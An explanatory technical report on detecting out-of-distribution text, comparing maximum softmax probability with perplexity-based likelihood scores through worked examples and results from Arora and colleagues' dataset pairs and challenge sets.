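# Detecting out-of-distribution text with likelihood scores and adversarial training

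## What does it mean to flag a text as out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. For text, the model is usually either a classifier, which gives each input one label from a fixed list, or a language model, which gives probabilities to sequences of words. Both return an output for any text, even text unlike their training data. Likelihood methods try to detect such text by measuring how probable it is under a model of the training data. Adversarial methods try to do so by training the model on deliberately altered or artificial examples, so that it recognises abnormal input or gives less confident predictions for it.

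Classifiers can fail on different kinds of input, as three examples show. In the first, a dialogue system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. Its designers did not foresee such requests and gave it no label for them, so it assigns one of the flight labels. In the second, a classifier trained to separate favourable from unfavourable film reviews receives book reviews, where the labels still apply but much of the vocabulary is new. In the third, someone takes a film review that the same classifier labels correctly and replaces a few words with synonyms until the label changes, although a human reader would understand the review exactly as before.

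*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses both the voucher request and the book reviews as examples, and calls the first semantic shift and the second background shift. The doctored review is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong.

### Semantic and background features

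Formally, the training data is a collection of texts x with labels y that follow some joint distribution p(x, y). A new text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from that distribution and OOD if it does not. The definition is relative to a training set, so a book review is OOD for the film classifier but ID for a classifier of book reviews.

Arora and colleagues then split the features of a text in two. Semantic features vary with the label: in a sentiment task, words such as "best" or "beautifully". Background features have the same distribution whatever the label is, as "movie" does when both good and bad reviews contain it. If the two sets of features are also independent of each other, the probability of a text factors into a product:

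p(x) = p(semantic features) × p

A text can be improbable because its semantic factor or its background factor is small. A class absent from the training data shrinks the semantic factor, and a change of domain, style or length shrinks the background factor. Which features count as semantic depends on the task. Genre is background when the labels are "favourable" and "unfavourable", but it would be semantic if the labels were genres.

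Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the two shifts often occur together in real text, and they classify each case by whichever is more prominent. That can be hard to judge, as a recent case with detectors of AI-written text shows. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram was near-perfect on older language models, but when GPT 5.4 came out on March 5, 2026, it marked only 34.0% of the abstracts that model wrote as fully or partly AI-written. (A new version of Pangram in May did much better.) No new class had appeared, since every text was still by a human or a machine. But the features that distinguished machine text had evidently changed, so it would be odd to call this only a background shift.

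Researchers also disagree about whether background shift should count. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) recognises both kinds of shift but defines the detection task by semantic shift. In its definition, the training data have K classes and the test data have K + 1, where the extra class contains everything new. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) likewise counts a text as OOD only if its true label is outside the training labels. On that definition, a book review is not OOD for the film classifier, because its label is still "favourable" or "unfavourable", and flagging it is a mistake. On the broader definition, which this report uses, the same flag is correct, so two papers can score the same detector differently on the same text.

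An adversarial example fits neither description neatly. An attacker makes it to fool a particular model, and it may stay close to ordinary training text, though how close is disputed. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, which attacks text classifiers without access to their internals. Human raters judged its altered texts legible, grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT, a widely used pretrained network, and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. The results may differ partly because Hauser and colleagues had people rate individual substitutions, not only whole texts. In any case, synonym swaps that change the classifier's output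 but preserve the meaning are rarer in experiments than the textbook definition suggests.

### Lack of knowledge and noise in the data

A flag is meant to express uncertainty, and machine learning distinguishes two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If a review says only "Well, that was certainly a film", more training reviews won't settle whether its author liked it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists new domains and new languages among the sources of epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty from OOD text is also epistemic, since the flight-booking system fails on a clear request about vouchers because its training data had no such requests.

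Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, set out the usual way of separating the two. It needs several models of the same task, and it uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the labels. Entropy is 0 bits when all the probability sits on one label and 1 bit when two labels share it equally. The decomposition reads:

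entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + mutual information

The average entropy of the models' individual predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information, which grows with disagreement among the models, represents epistemic uncertainty. For example, if two models both give 50/50 for two labels, the averaged prediction and each individual prediction have 1 bit of entropy. The mutual information is the difference, 0 bits, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If one model gives 100/0 and the other 0/100, the averaged prediction is still 50/50 with 1 bit of entropy, but each individual prediction has 0 bits, so the uncertainty is all epistemic. The averaged prediction alone cannot distinguish these cases. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split is a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as noise under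 one choice of model and features and as ignorance under another. The split is still a useful guide to what an OOD score should respond to.

A single classifier supplies just one distribution over the labels, and that distribution need not spread out on unfamiliar text at all. The reason lies partly in the last step of the computation. The network produces a raw number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

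p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential grows so fast that modest gaps between the raw numbers produce probabilities close to one. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. The probabilities must also add up to one over the known classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The network gave the digit it chose an average probability of 91%.

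Unsupported requests in text can also be hard to detect because they can share phrasing with supported ones. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) gives the example of a phone with no Bluetooth module. Its assistant may well give "Turn on the Bluetooth please" a high score, since "Turn on … please" is common among the requests it supports.

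Background shift can escape the softmax for a more basic reason. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given a text is proportional to

p × p(semantic | y) × p(y)

and the background term is the same for every label, so it cancels. An ideal classifier ignores background features entirely. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem of two clusters of points, where the best linear classifier puts a weight of exactly zero on each background feature. However far the background moves, its output stays put.

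Stronger pretrained networks have not removed the problem. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained network of the same type as BERT, to separate human from machine writing. They trained it on nine topic domains and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been the test domain. Although the test domain was always absent from training, the classifier gave 99.4% of the 10,000 test texts a machine probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. Only 69% of these near-certain verdicts were right, and 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts were classified as machine-written with near certainty.

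Calibration does not solve this problem either. When a calibrated model is 80% confident in its answers, it is right 80% of the time, and developers can rescale a model's outputs on held-out data until this roughly holds. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this correction applies to in-distribution data, and that the corrected confidence can still be wrongly high once the data shift.

### The baseline score

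All this might seem to rule out the softmax as a source of warnings. Hendrycks and Gimpel drew a milder conclusion. The number itself misleads, but it still tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ID inputs, and a detector needs only that difference. Their score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that a classifier gives to its top class:

MSP(x) = max over k of p(y = k | x)

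MSP requires no extra training and no OOD data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the same work with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) treat it as the standard point of reference.

Like MSP, every detector discussed in this report uses a score s(x) and a threshold γ. If high scores mean familiar text, the detector flags x when s(x) < γ. The inequality is reversed for scores that run the other way, such as perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable under a language model. The methods differ in how they compute s.

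The threshold usually comes from held-out ID text. Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 film reviews out of training, computes the score of each and sorts them from lowest to highest. If the developer sets γ at the 50th lowest score, the 5% quantile, the detector will flag about 5% of future film reviews. The reviews must be held out because a model is often more confident on texts it was trained on. This procedure needs no OOD examples, which is useful because developers seldom know in advance what OOD text will arrive. However, it fixes only one of the two error rates, because the developer cannot learn from film reviews how many of the book reviews fall below γ.

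The response to a flag depends on the application. Arora and colleagues list abstaining, asking a person for feedback and gathering more information. Hu and colleagues describe a user asking a medical assistant about taking Xanax, an addictive drug, for anxiety. The system says yes without establishing how severe the anxiety is. An estimate of uncertainty could have led it to withhold the answer or pass the question to a professional. They also mention routing the input to a better but more expensive model. In a dialogue system, designers can use flagged requests to find missing labels.

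A model can label unfamiliar text correctly, so flagging that text is not always the right response. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. The model labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. A perfect OOD detector would have flagged every Yelp review, and rejecting them all would have discarded mostly correct answers. Because OOD detection and error detection are different tasks, Hendrycks and Gimpel evaluate them separately.

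### How to measure a detector

Since the threshold is adjustable, researchers usually want a measure that does not depend on it. The common choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen ID text gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen OOD text.

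Suppose three ID texts have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three OOD texts have scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine pairs of one ID text and one OOD text.

| ID score | OOD scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Papers often report AUROC as a percentage.

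The AUROC of MSP ranges from very good to barely better than chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on networks that are small by today's standards. With a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, MSP scored 0.95 at separating those reviews from customer reviews of products. With a classifier of newsgroup posts, it scored 0.75 against posts from five newsgroups left out of training. With a network that tagged parts of speech in newspaper text, it scored 0.61 against weblogs, which are close in style to newspapers, and the network's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%. The noise images are the clearest case where confidence is misleading as a number but still ranks inputs well, since average confidence was 91% and the AUROC was 0.90. In the SST-2 and Yelp experiment by Arora and colleagues, where the classifier worked equally well on both sources, MSP scored only 0.575.

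A detector with a high AUROC may still be unusable, because using it requires choosing a threshold. Shen and colleagues show how far AUROC and detection rate can differ, though their task is to separate human from machine text rather than ID from OOD. On familiar domains, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.982 and detected 80.1% of machine texts when the threshold allowed 1% of human texts to be misclassified as machine-written. On unseen domains, the average AUROC fell only to 0.934, but the detection rate fell to 58.8%. In a harder test, they trained on one benchmark and tested on another, and one pair of benchmarks gave an AUROC of 0.920 but a detection rate of 4.2%.

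For this reason many papers also report FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. Papers differ on which class is positive. Lang and colleagues treat ID text as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID texts. Arora and colleagues treat OOD text as positive and call the measure FAR95, so theirs is the share of ID texts wrongly flagged when the detector flags 95% of OOD texts.

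For the six scores above, FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive. With only three texts in each class, catching 95% of the positives means catching all three. If ID is positive, the threshold must drop to 0.4 to accept every ID text, which also accepts one of the three OOD texts, the one at 0.8, so FPR95 is 33%. If OOD is positive, the threshold must rise just above 0.8 to flag every OOD text, which also flags two of the three ID texts, those at 0.7 and 0.4, so FPR95 is 67%. AUROC is 0.78 either way, because reversing the sign of every score and swapping the classes leaves each pair in the same order. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers treat the same class as positive.

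## How does the likelihood of a text become an uncertainty score?

A classifier can miss background shift, but a model of the inputs themselves responds to every feature of a text. The idea of using such a model as a safeguard predates today's language models. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) wrote that engineers in industry struggled to show that a trained neural network would remain reliable in routine use. He identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of error, described a quantitative measure of novelty, and demonstrated it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

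Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, restate the proposal in modern terms. A developer fits a second model, p(x), to the classifier's training inputs and withholds the classifier's prediction wherever p(x) is low, because the classifier probably saw too few examples in that region to decide reliably.

There is also a formal argument for such a threshold. Suppose that a share π of incoming texts is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text x is in-distribution are

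odds = (1 − π) × p_in(x) / (π × p_out(x))

where p_in and p_out are the distributions of ID and OOD inputs. Developers rarely know p_out. But if they assume that it is uniform, p_out(x) is the same constant for every x and the odds depend on p_in(x) alone. The best possible rule is then to flag x whenever p_in(x) falls below a threshold. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives this argument, building on Bishop.

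The uniform assumption suits text poorly. A uniform distribution over sequences of 200 tokens, the words or fragments of words that language models process, would produce almost nothing but gibberish, whereas book reviews and requests for meal vouchers are ordinary English. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) also raises the possibility that Bishop's early success was a coincidence, or that it depended on the small number of features in his model. The case for using a likelihood threshold on text therefore rests more on experiments than on the formal argument.

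### Computing perplexity

For text, p(x) is a language model, usually an autoregressive one, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, these predictions multiply to the probability of the whole text:

p(x) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_T | x_1, …, x_(T−1))

where T is the number of tokens. Since tokens are discrete, the product is a true probability. A model of continuous inputs, such as sensor readings, gives a density instead, and one has to integrate it over a region to obtain a probability.

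A developer who wants to protect the film-review classifier would proceed as follows:

1. Collect film reviews from the same source as the classifier's training data, without labels, and set some of them aside.
2. Train a language model on the rest or, more commonly, fine-tune a pretrained one. Arora and colleagues, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, for a single pass through the ID text.
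3. Run the model on a new text, take the logarithm of the probability it gives to each actual token, and add up the logarithms.
4. Divide the sum by the number of tokens, reverse the sign and exponentiate. The result is the perplexity.
5. Flag the text if its perplexity exceeds a threshold chosen on the reviews set aside in the first step.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) × sum over t of ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) )

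Suppose the new text is "The film was dull" and the model gives its four tokens the probabilities below. The last column shows the negative natural logarithm of each probability, in nats, which is larger for less expected tokens.

| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| film | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| was | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| dull | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.0005, and the negative logarithms add up to 7.60 nats. Dividing by four gives 1.90 nats per token, and exp(1.90) gives a perplexity of about 6.7, which corresponds to choosing each token from 6.7 equally probable candidates. If the sentence ended in "amortised" instead, and the model gave that word a probability of 0.0005, the perplexity would rise to about 21.

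Some papers report the inverse of this number under the same name. Arora and colleagues' formula has no minus sign, so their "perplexity" for the example would be 1/6.7, or 0.15, and high values would mean familiar text. Both conventions give the same AUROC as long as the detector flags the correct end of the scale, but a threshold from one would be meaningless in the other. Perplexities from two language models are also hard to compare directly, because the models may split the same text into different tokens.

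### Why the score divides by length

Every additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so long texts have tiny likelihoods however ordinary they are. For example, a text of 10 tokens with an average negative log-likelihood of 4 nats per token totals 40 nats, while a text of 200 tokens averaging 3 nats totals 600. The raw likelihood therefore makes the longer text look far stranger, although its tokens were easier to predict on average. Perplexity, the exponential of the per-token average, reverses the order, at about 55 for the short text and 20 for the long one.

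Arora and colleagues used IMDB film reviews, which are full paragraphs, as ID texts and SST-2 film reviews of one or two sentences as OOD texts. Perplexity gave an AUROC of 0.969, but the raw log-likelihood gave one close to 0, which means that nearly every OOD text had a higher likelihood than nearly every ID text. They suspect that the difference in length was the cause. If so, swapping the two datasets would make the raw log-likelihood look like an excellent detector, because the OOD texts would then be the long ones. This problem rarely arises in image research, where a model's inputs usually all have the same size.

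Length still affects the score after dividing by it, because an average over few tokens is noisier than an average over many. Suppose the negative log-probabilities of single tokens are roughly independent and have a standard deviation of 3 nats. Their average then has a standard deviation of 1 nat over 9 tokens and 0.2 nats over 225 tokens. With a single threshold for all texts, many false alarms will therefore be short ID texts that happen to contain one or two rare words. A developer with enough ID text can set separate thresholds for short and long inputs.

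Dividing by length also departs from Bishop's proposal, since perplexity is no longer the probability of the input. An unusual length can be a sign of OOD text, as when a system built for one-line requests receives a whole email, and perplexity removes that sign by design. This usually helps in practice, because length affects raw likelihood so strongly that it can hide all other differences between texts.

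### What the method needs

The method requires the probability of every token and a sample of in-distribution text. The first requirement excludes some commercial models. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that many companies offer their models only through an interface that reveals neither the parameters nor the output probabilities.

The language model that computes the score can be separate from the classifier whose inputs it checks. Arora and colleagues scored texts with GPT-2, while their classifier was a RoBERTa model of about the same size. A developer could therefore check a classifier's inputs without access to the classifier, using only a sample of text similar to its training data. The method needs no labels and no examples of OOD text.

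Perplexity is computed independently of the classifier, which has advantages and drawbacks. In the SST-2 and Yelp experiment by Arora and colleagues, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.987, while MSP did little better than chance. But the classifier performed equally well on both sources, so texts flagged as coming from a new source were no more likely to be misclassified. A language model trained without the labels gives no direct information about which texts the classifier will get wrong.

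Masked language models such as BERT require a different calculation. They learn to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so their predictions do not follow the chain rule. One can still hide each token in turn, record the log-probability that the model gives to the correct token, and add up the results. The sum is the pseudo-log-likelihood:

PLL(x) = sum over t of ln p(x_t | all other tokens of x)

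A masked model's pseudo-log-likelihood is the sum of each token's log probability when that token is hidden and the rest are visible. This sum can count the same information twice, so it is not the logarithm of a true probability. For example, an autoregressive model might give "San" a probability of 0.01 and then "Francisco" 0.5, for a product of 0.005. A masked model predicts "San" with "Francisco" in view and might give it 0.99. If it also gives "Francisco" 0.5, the product is 0.495. Fixed phrases therefore look much more probable than they are. The score can still rank texts, and a developer can average it over tokens as before, but the standard procedure runs the model once for each hidden token instead of once for the whole text.

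### Does likelihood track closeness to the training data?

A high perplexity is a useful warning only if a model tends to give lower probabilities to text that its training data cover poorly. The way language models learn provides some reason to expect this. Training maximises the average log-likelihood of the training texts. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution p is from the true distribution p*:

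KL(p*, p) ≈ −(average of ln p(x) over the training texts) − entropy of p*

The entropy of p* does not depend on the model, so training can reduce the divergence only by raising the likelihood of the training texts. Probabilities sum to one, so other texts lose probability as the training texts gain it. But the objective contains no OOD texts and does not control which other texts lose the most. Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models could even give OOD images a higher likelihood than ID ones.

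*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) lists as false the belief that a low p(x) indicates a lack of training samples. Text makes it easy to see why this belief is doubtful. The 200-token text at 3 nats per token has a likelihood of exp(−600), which is less than 10^−260. That exact text is very unlikely to appear in the training data, but the data may contain thousands of similar texts. A text's likelihood is therefore informative only when compared with the likelihoods of other texts, and whether that comparison reflects how well the training data covers the text has to be tested empirically.

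Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) checked this directly in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They studied whether language models still distinguish true statements from false ones when the wording becomes unusual, and they used perplexity to measure how unusual it was. Outsiders usually cannot compare such a measure with a model's training data, because most developers do not release that data. OLMo, a family of open language models, is an exception because its pretraining corpus, the three-trillion-token Dolma, is public.

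For the check, Haller and colleagues used a set of simple true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals. They produced altered versions of the whole set by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, negating the statements, rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They then compared the average perplexity of each version under OLMo with the frequency of its 6-grams, or sequences of six tokens, in Dolma. For a statement with m such sequences, the frequency measure is

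log-average count = log( (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_m) / m )

where c_i is the number of times the i-th sequence occurs in the corpus.

The correlation between perplexity and this count was −0.69, with 10 degrees of freedom and p < 0.05. Versions whose word sequences were more common in the training data tended to have lower perplexity, as the method assumes. Haller and colleagues also repeated their main analysis with the counts in place of perplexity, and again found that models separate true from false statements less well as the wording becomes less familiar.

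This is real but limited support. Ten degrees of freedom imply only twelve data points, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.2 to −0.9. Even that interval assumes independent points, whereas these are all versions of the same statements, some of which differ only in the amount of noise. Each point is also an average over a whole dataset. A detector has to judge one text at a time, and a relationship between averages can be much stronger than the relationship between the individual texts behind them. (The appendices are not entirely clear about the model either: one attributes the perplexities to OLMo 7B Instruct, while another mentions OLMo 2 13B.)

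The 6-gram count is an imperfect measure of familiarity. Because it averages before taking the logarithm, one stock phrase can dominate it. A statement whose three 6-grams occur 0, 0 and 3,000 times in the corpus gets the same score as one whose 6-grams occur 1,000 times each. This flaw may explain some of the disagreement between perplexity and the count.

Haller and colleagues also found that translating the statements into French or Spanish did not measurably raise their perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, even though it changed nearly every word. This is probably because Llama's training data included plenty of both languages. Negating the statements also left perplexity unchanged, although it turned true statements into false ones and vice versa. Perplexity therefore seems to reflect how usual the wording is for a given model, and it can miss changes in meaning that leave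 the wording ordinary.

### Which training data?

The OLMo check compares perplexity with a pretraining corpus, but a developer protecting a film-review classifier is concerned with the much smaller set of reviews used to train it. A book review is still OOD for that classifier, even if the language model that computes the score was pretrained on thousands of book reviews from the web.

When a general-purpose language model answers questions, the relevant training data include its pretraining corpus, so the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text is hard to find. Huang and colleagues observe that the training data of large language models are either unknown or too vast to search realistically, so it is impractical to confirm that a piece of knowledge lies outside them. Perplexity is attractive here because it requires no search, but without one, users can seldom verify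 that a perplexity score has classified a text correctly.

Fine-tuning a language model on a smaller collection of text makes its likelihood score depend more on that collection. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and tested how well each model's likelihood score distinguished its film reviews from Yelp reviews. The AUROC was 0.987 with SST-2 as the ID data and 0.779 with IMDB. Both models had the same pretraining, so the difference comes from the film reviews. One plausible reason is that IMDB and Yelp reviews are both longer texts written by ordinary viewers or customers, whereas SST-2 consists of short sentences.

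However, fine-tuning does not erase what the model learned before. Suppose a pretrained model gives film reviews an average perplexity of 28 and book reviews 26, so that it would rank the book reviews as more familiar. Fine-tuning on film reviews might lower these averages to 18 and 22, with book reviews improving too because they share much of their language with film reviews. The order is now correct, but the gap of 4 may be small compared with the variation among individual reviews, much of which reflects how predictable each one is as English. The drop in perplexity separates the two groups more clearly, at 10 for film reviews and only 4 for book reviews. Likelihood ratios use this kind of comparison between two models.

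## When does likelihood miss unfamiliar text, and why?

Perplexity detects some kinds of OOD text almost perfectly but ranks others as more familiar than ID text. Arora and colleagues made the founding comparison, testing perplexity against MSP on 14 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Their GPT-2 and RoBERTa models are small and old by current standards, so the pattern of the results matters more than the exact scores.

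### Fourteen pairs of datasets

Six of the pairs come from the SST-2, IMDB and Yelp review datasets. Another six come from three natural language inference (NLI) datasets, SNLI, MNLI and RTE, which take their sentences from different sources. An NLI classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Arora and colleagues treat these twelve pairs as background shifts.

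The remaining two pairs are semantic shifts, in which new classes appear. The first uses the 5 most frequent categories of HuffPost news as ID data and the remaining 36 as OOD data. The second splits Wikipedia texts from DBPedia in the same way, with 4 of the 14 classes as ID data. The last column of the table gives the classifier's accuracy on the OOD texts and, in brackets, the difference from its ID accuracy in percentage points.

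| ID data | OOD data | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of MSP | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.979 | 0.662 | 92.0% (−1.8) |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | 94.4% (+0.6) |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 | 89.2% (−6.3) |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | 95.4% (−0.1) |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | 88.9% (−9.3) |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.866 | 0.618 | 93.2% (−5.0) |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | 67.5% (−22.6) |
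| SNLI | MNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 | 77.9% (−12.2) |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | 82.0% (+6.9) |
| RTE | MNLI | 0.814 | 0.555 | 77.3% (+2.2) |
| MNLI | SNLI | 0.757 | 0.561 | 80.4% (−4.4) |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | 76.5% (−8.3) |
| News, 5 classes | News, 36 classes | 0.602 | 0.789 | – |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | – |

Perplexity had a higher AUROC than MSP on 11 of the 12 background-shift pairs, but a lower one on both semantic-shift pairs. Arora and colleagues also split MNLI into five genres, such as fiction and telephone conversations, and tested each genre against the other four. Perplexity had the higher AUROC in all 20 comparisons, ranging from 0.606 to 0.927, while MSP stayed near chance, between 0.453 and 0.592.

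Real datasets differ in many ways at once, so Arora and colleagues also varied each shift separately. For background shift, they added 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 reviews, using Wikipedia for the ID reviews and online comments for the OOD ones. The more text they added, the better perplexity separated the two groups, while MSP was less sensitive to the change. For semantic shift, they moved news categories from the ID set to the OOD set, ten at a time, and MSP was more sensitive than perplexity.

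MSP tends to miss background shift because background features cancel out of an ideal classifier's predictions. The likelihood keeps both sets of features:

ln p(x) = ln p(semantic features) + ln p

A background shift therefore lowers the likelihood directly. But background features also vary among ID texts, which makes a semantic shift harder to detect. In a simulation, Arora and colleagues drew points with 40 semantic and 160 background features, all normally distributed. The log density of one feature has a standard deviation of about 0.7 nats, so the total for the 160 background features has a standard deviation of about 9 nats. A semantic shift that lowers the log-likelihood by 5 nats would be hard to detect against that variation, whereas a classifier ignores background features.

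The simulation used the true density and the optimal classifier rather than trained approximations, and density still did worse than the classifier under semantic shift. So a more accurate language model would not necessarily remove this weakness.

For comparison, Arora and colleagues trained a detector on real OOD examples, using only word counts. It scored at least 0.967 on every background-shift pair, so vocabulary alone is enough to identify the source of those texts. On the news pair it scored only 0.720, below MSP, presumably because categories on one news site share much of their vocabulary. Two pairs are also weak evidence about semantic shift in general, and on DBPedia the better method depends on the measure. Perplexity had the lower false-alarm rate there at 95% detection, although it still flagged 78.3% of the ID texts.

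### Correct flags on correct answers

Like the SST-2 classifier, the IMDB classifier stayed accurate on Yelp reviews. It lost only 0.1 points, so correctly flagging these reviews as out-of-distribution would again discard mostly correct answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the classifier to the new domain may be better when background shift is the main change.

Flags are more useful when a classifier trained on SNLI receives RTE examples, because its accuracy drops by 22.6 points. Perplexity does not distinguish this harmful shift from the harmless one between SST-2 and Yelp. Its AUROC was 0.946 for the harmful shift and 0.987 for the harmless one. MSP followed the loss of accuracy more closely, with AUROCs of 0.787 and 0.575 respectively. When the RTE classifier did better on SNLI than on its own ID data, MSP's AUROC fell below chance. This is a failure of OOD detection, but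 it reasonably reflects where the classifier makes mistakes.

This contrast may weaken as classifiers get larger. When Arora and colleagues used a RoBERTa classifier with 355 million parameters, MSP improved greatly on IMDB against Yelp and closed the gap with perplexity, while the news results barely changed. They speculate that larger classifiers keep some background features in their internal representations.

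### Texts built to expose weaknesses

Researchers also build challenge sets, whose examples target known faults of classifiers. Arora and colleagues tested eight of these sets. They used IMDB as the ID data for the first row below and MNLI for the others.

| Challenge set | How the texts were made | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual IMDB | Minimal human edits that reverse the label | 0.535 | 0.637 |
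| HANS | Templates whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| Word Overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| Spelling Errors | One misspelled word in the premise | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| Length Mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 0.196 | 0.516 |
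| Numerical Reasoning | Inferences about quantities, with much shared wording | 0.275 | 0.758 |
| Antonym | Hypothesis copied from the premise with a word replaced by its opposite | 0.045 | 0.553 |

On HANS, perplexity detected the unfamiliar text, but MSP did not. The HANS templates produce sentences unlike those in MNLI, which raises perplexity. The classifier, however, had learned from its training data to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, so it stayed confident even when sentences shared words without entailment.

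Perplexity failed to detect small edits. In a 200-token review, replacing three words with ones that are each 4 nats more surprising would raise the average by only 0.06 nats per token, far less than the usual difference between two reviews. This may explain the near-chance scores on the counterfactual reviews, and Arora and colleagues give the same reason for Negation and Word Overlap.

On the last three sets, perplexity did far worse than chance because the texts contain repetition, which language models predict easily. Suppose an NLI example has 30 tokens averaging 3.5 nats, which gives a total of 105 nats and a perplexity of 33. Adding "and true is true" five times makes the text about 20 tokens longer. If the first copy adds 20 nats and the remaining 16 tokens add 0.25 nats each, the total rises to 129 nats over 50 tokens. Perplexity falls to 13 because the average token is easier to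 predict, even though the whole text is much less probable.

Dividing the likelihood score by text length creates a weakness. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get OOD text past a detector based on a language model.

The Antonym set does not depend on length in this way. When a hypothesis copies its premise except for one word, almost all of it is predictable, and even the raw likelihood can exceed that of an ordinary pair with two differently worded sentences. Perplexity separated these texts from the ID data, but they had the low perplexities that the detector treats as familiar. The AUROC was 0.045, so a detector that flagged the lowest perplexities instead would have scored 0.955.

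### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihoods

Image researchers had already found such reversals. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN photographs of house numbers. The score was bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. Like the average negative log-probability per token, it is lower for more probable inputs.

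The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per value and the house numbers 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the unfamiliar house-number images averaged about 3,300 fewer bits each. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing similarly averaged 2.96 bits per value on new clothing pictures and 1.83 on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

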